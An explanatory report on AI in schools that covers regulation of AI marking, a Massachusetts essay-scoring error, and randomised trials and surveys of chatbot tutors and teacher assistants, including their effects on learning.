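The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their developers have to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people should be aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU both backed postponing them to 2 December 2027.

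Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in 2024 that its rules require human judgement in marking, so an exam board can't use AI as the only marker of a student's work. A model could still assist a human marker. How much protection the rules give then depends on whether the human reads the essay properly or just approves the model's mark.

Massachusetts's education department, DESE, uses both people and software to score essays in its English tests. The software learns from essays that people have scored, and people check its work by also scoring 10% of the essays it marks. In 2025, the software scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays wrongly, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

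In mid-July, while districts were checking their preliminary results, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell saw that some scores didn't match the students' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays scored again. The state said the problem was resolved by early August and publicly attributed it to "a technical issue".

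If the 10% that people scored were a random sample, they would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. Those 140 would hardly have changed an average across 75,000 essays, since people and software must have disagreed about thousands of others for ordinary reasons. A check for large disagreements, such as a 0 from the software and a 6 from a person, would have been much more likely to find the fault before the scores reached Lowell.

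## What trials and surveys show about teaching with language models

Suppose the student whose essay got 4 out of 6 asks a chatbot to write the missing paragraph about the shopkeepers. The revised essay might get a 5, but the student may be no better at answering objections, and a teacher who sees only the essay can't tell. To find out, someone has to compare what students produce with help to what they can do without it. Randomised trials do this, and researchers can run them without understanding how the model works.

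### The risks that educators foresaw

Early in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, *ChatGPT for Good?* by Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues set out what language models might do for schools and what could go wrong. It was a mostly hopeful position paper with no new experiment. Only some of the risks it listed have much to do with a model's size or how little people understand it.

| Risk | How far it depends on size or opacity |
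|---|---|
| Learners rely on the model too heavily | Hardly at all, since a friend who hands over answers poses the same risk |
| Teachers rely on it too heavily | Hardly at all, since any source of ready-made lessons could have this effect |
| Students believe false information | Partly, because larger models tend to know more facts, but their mistakes are just as fluent |
| Explanations and examples are biased | Partly, because a large undocumented corpus makes the cause harder to trace |
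| Students' personal data leaks | Mostly on what the supplier stores, though larger models also memorise more of their training text |
| Schools can't afford it | Largely on size and on how long the model reasons |
| Some students lose out | Partly on cost, and partly on how well the model works in languages other than English |

Kasneci and colleagues thought all of these were manageable if teachers stayed involved and students learned to check what they read. They worried that easy answers would make learners less willing to investigate for themselves. Researchers have tested that worry better than the others.

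### Practising with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the best-known trial. It involved nearly a thousand students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

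Only the practice differed. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups:

- The control group had its textbook and notes.
- The second group also had "GPT Base", a plain chat window running on GPT-4.
- The third had "GPT Tutor", the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included correct solutions and common mistakes, which teachers had written.

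| Group | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each tool.)

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. The exam loss was about five points out of 100, with a margin of error from about one point to ten. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on the exam, so its safeguards prevented the harm but did not measurably improve learning over a textbook.

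The chatbot was often wrong, but its errors do not seem to explain the loss. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. Yet students did no worse on exam problems that matched the ones where its reasoning tended to fail. They seem to have copied its answers during practice. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered their practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although anyone following the working should have caught the arithmetic slips more easily.

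A newer model that solved every problem would therefore stop giving students false information, but they could still copy its answers and might be even more tempted to. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in giving hints and in having the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't show which mattered more. It also can't show what the students remembered months later, because each exam came straight after practice.

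### Tutors that make students try first

A trial in a Harvard physics course, published by Gregory Kestin and colleagues in 2025, had a much better result. Each of 194 students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, with the topics swapped for half the students. The typical gain in knowledge was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class, and the typical student spent 49 minutes on the tutor's lesson, compared with an hour in class.

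The tutor resembled the guarded one in Turkey. Its instructions were to encourage students to try before it revealed an answer, and Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to the broadcaster KQED. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the researchers see its main use as introducing difficult material, which would free class time for harder problems and group projects.

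A guarded tutor beat a good class at Harvard but only matched a textbook in Turkey. The Harvard students were older, attended a very selective university, and could work at their own pace. They were also learning the material for the first time, whereas the Turkish students were revising. Any of these differences might explain the results. The Harvard tests also came immediately after the lessons and covered only two topics.

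Hints from a language model can also help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two kinds of hint didn't differ significantly. "Equivalent" is too strong a word for this result, because the study had only about 23 people for each combination of condition and subject area and could easily have missed a real difference in any one subject.

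In another randomised trial, a GPT-4o tutor personalised the problems it set high school students. Their final test scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The researchers equate it to six to nine months of extra schooling, but such conversions depend heavily on how much students normally learn in a year. The loss from the plain chatbot in Turkey was about 0.2 standard deviations.

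### When the teacher uses the model

A language model can advise a human tutor instead of talking to students directly. In 2024 Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested Tutor CoPilot, a tool that does this during online lessons. When a child made a mistake, the tool suggested replies, and the tutor could send one, edit it or ignore it. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Children whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Among children with the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

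A larger trial with classroom teachers, released in June 2026, had the opposite result. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI assistant while the others taught as usual. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations among students whose teachers had the assistant, and these students rated their courses as less enjoyable and less interesting.

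FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a study in which teachers had an AI tool for ten weeks and used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement didn't change. But among teachers whose students had already been getting lower marks, students' external exam scores and confidence fell.

Weaker tutors' students gained the most in America, while weaker teachers' students lost the most in Turkey. One plausible reason is that Tutor CoPilot responded to a particular child's mistake and the tutor had to decide on the spot what to do with the suggestion, whereas a teacher can hand out a generated worksheet without reading it closely. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft and weaker ones use it as it is, but this is a guess, because nobody observed the lessons or analysed the materials.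 The control teachers in the Turkish trial could also use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of having this assistant and can't show what teaching without AI would have achieved.

### What the wider research has measured

Delikoura and colleagues tried to find every good study of the possible harms of language models in education. They searched five databases in May 2025, and three reviewers screened the 3,453 records they found. They kept 69 studies and added a much-cited one on brain activity. They excluded studies that recorded only people's perceptions, and required each study to report risks or results from which a reader could infer them. The review is therefore a good guide to which harms researchers have looked for, but it can't show how often models do more harm than good.

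Among the studies of students using models directly, nine reported effects on thinking or on how students manage their own learning, and seven reported changes in behaviour such as over-reliance. Four mentioned privacy, and only one dealt with invented facts, though that is probably the fault people discuss most.

Several findings resemble the Turkish result. In an eleven-week school study, students with a language model handed in more assignments, got higher marks on them and wrote more, but did worse on creativity and on a later test of knowledge. A June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, raises the same concern about word problems, though FutureEd notes that one study can't settle how common the problem is. Warnings may not be enough to prevent it, since law students who had just taken a course covering the limits of these tools still became less careful about checking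 what a chatbot wrote.

Delikoura and colleagues connect faults in the model to effects on learners in three stages:

1. In the interaction stage, the student types a prompt instead of planning, and the fluent, confident reply invites trust.
2. In the monitoring stage, the student has to judge the reply, and may absorb an error or a bias without noticing.
3. In the outcome stage, the student has learned less or become more dependent, and so starts the next task with a weaker habit of planning.

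They present this as a way of organising the evidence and say that nobody has validated it. It fits the research on over-trust well but the Turkish trial less well, because the chatbot's mistakes don't seem to have caused the loss there. A tutor that made no mistakes could start the same cycle if it gave answers on request.

In the brain-activity study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote short essays. They wrote in groups of about 18, one without help, one with a search engine and one with a chatbot. Only 18 people in total returned for the final session. Connections between brain regions were strongest in those who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used the chatbot, who also had trouble quoting their own essays. But people naturally compose less when a chatbot writes for them, and the recordings can't show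 whether that has any lasting effect. The review's claim that such tools "reshape the underlying cognitive architecture" is much stronger than a study of 54 people can support.

### What surveys add

Surveys can at least show how many people are exposed to these risks. About 85% of American public school teachers said they had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, according to The Conversation's *More and more teachers and students are using AI*. In a 2025 survey by the research institute RAND, 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers said they used it for school. Much of the gap may come from differences in which teachers the surveys included and what they counted as use.

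RAND also found that 54% of students used AI for school, and that more than 80% said their teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork. Some 61% of parents and 55% of high school students thought greater use would harm critical thinking, compared with 22% of school district leaders. Kasneci and colleagues cite a pilot study of European teachers who were keen to bring AI into their lessons but had few AI-specific skills.

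All this is opinion, which is a poor measure of learning. In the first Turkish trial, both groups of students who practised with a chatbot overestimated how much it had helped them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, though their exam scores had fallen. Those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it, but they hadn't.

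### What a school can find out for itself

A school could run a small trial by giving half its classes the tool for a few weeks, then setting everyone the same test without devices. It would choose the classes at random so that the keenest teachers don't all end up with the tool. The difficulty is finding enough students. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly 16/*d*² students, which is about 700 for a gain of 0.15 and 400 for a loss of 0.2. Assigning whole classes raises the number further, because classmates tend to do similarly well.

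Few schools have that many students in one course, so most will have to pool results with other schools or rely on published trials. A single school can still look for the warning sign seen in Turkey, where practice scores rose sharply but unaided scores didn't.

GPT Base and GPT Tutor both narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. Delikoura and colleagues describe a study in which models adapted teaching material differently depending on how the student was described, with the largest disparities for income and disability. A school can test for this by requesting the same lesson several times and changing only the description of the student. It can as easily check whether a model fits its curriculum. When researchers used GPT-3.5 to match students' answers to official learning objectives, it did well with American standards, poorly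 with England's, and had no measurable success with those of Ireland or South Korea.

A school can't learn this way whether the result will last. The plain and guarded chatbots in Turkey ran on the same model and differed by about a page of instructions that students never saw. A supplier could rewrite such a page overnight, which would make the school's results as out of date as a new model would. Researchers have the same difficulty, since several studies in the review don't report which version of GPT they used.

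*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* offers some reassurance. It pooled the results of many studies and found that neither the platform nor the model version made a statistically significant difference. The paper suggests that ordinary teaching tasks rarely needed more than the earlier models could do. But a difference may still exist, and comparing versions is little help in predicting the effect of a change in a tutor's instructions. Looking inside the model wouldn't settle the matter either, because even a complete account of GPT-4's parameters would not have let anyone predict how many Turkish teenagers would copy the answers.

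England's Department for Education first published product safety standards for generative AI in January 2025 and last updated them on 19 January 2026, according to the department's *Generative AI* (2025). The standards are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges, but schools and colleges can also use them to decide what to ask when choosing a product. They include sections on filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, design and testing, and governance. The 2026 version adds cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

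The Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI products include a section on cognitive development. Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* explains that this section responds to the risk of "cognitive offload", in which students leave the thinking to the machine. According to the guidance, the standards may have to change as evidence accumulates. The department is working with the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* project to collect practical examples of what the standards mean.

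A supplier can follow the standards without showing that students learn from its product. A school could use the heading on design and testing to ask which model and instructions the company tested, how students did afterwards without help, and whether the company repeated the test after its last update. The school may first have to find out that its software uses AI. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government was making sure that schools and parents knew about, and agreed to, AI features in software such as Google Workspace for Education before primary pupils could use them. The minister replied that any use of AI by pupils needed careful assessment, and referred to the product standards (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026).
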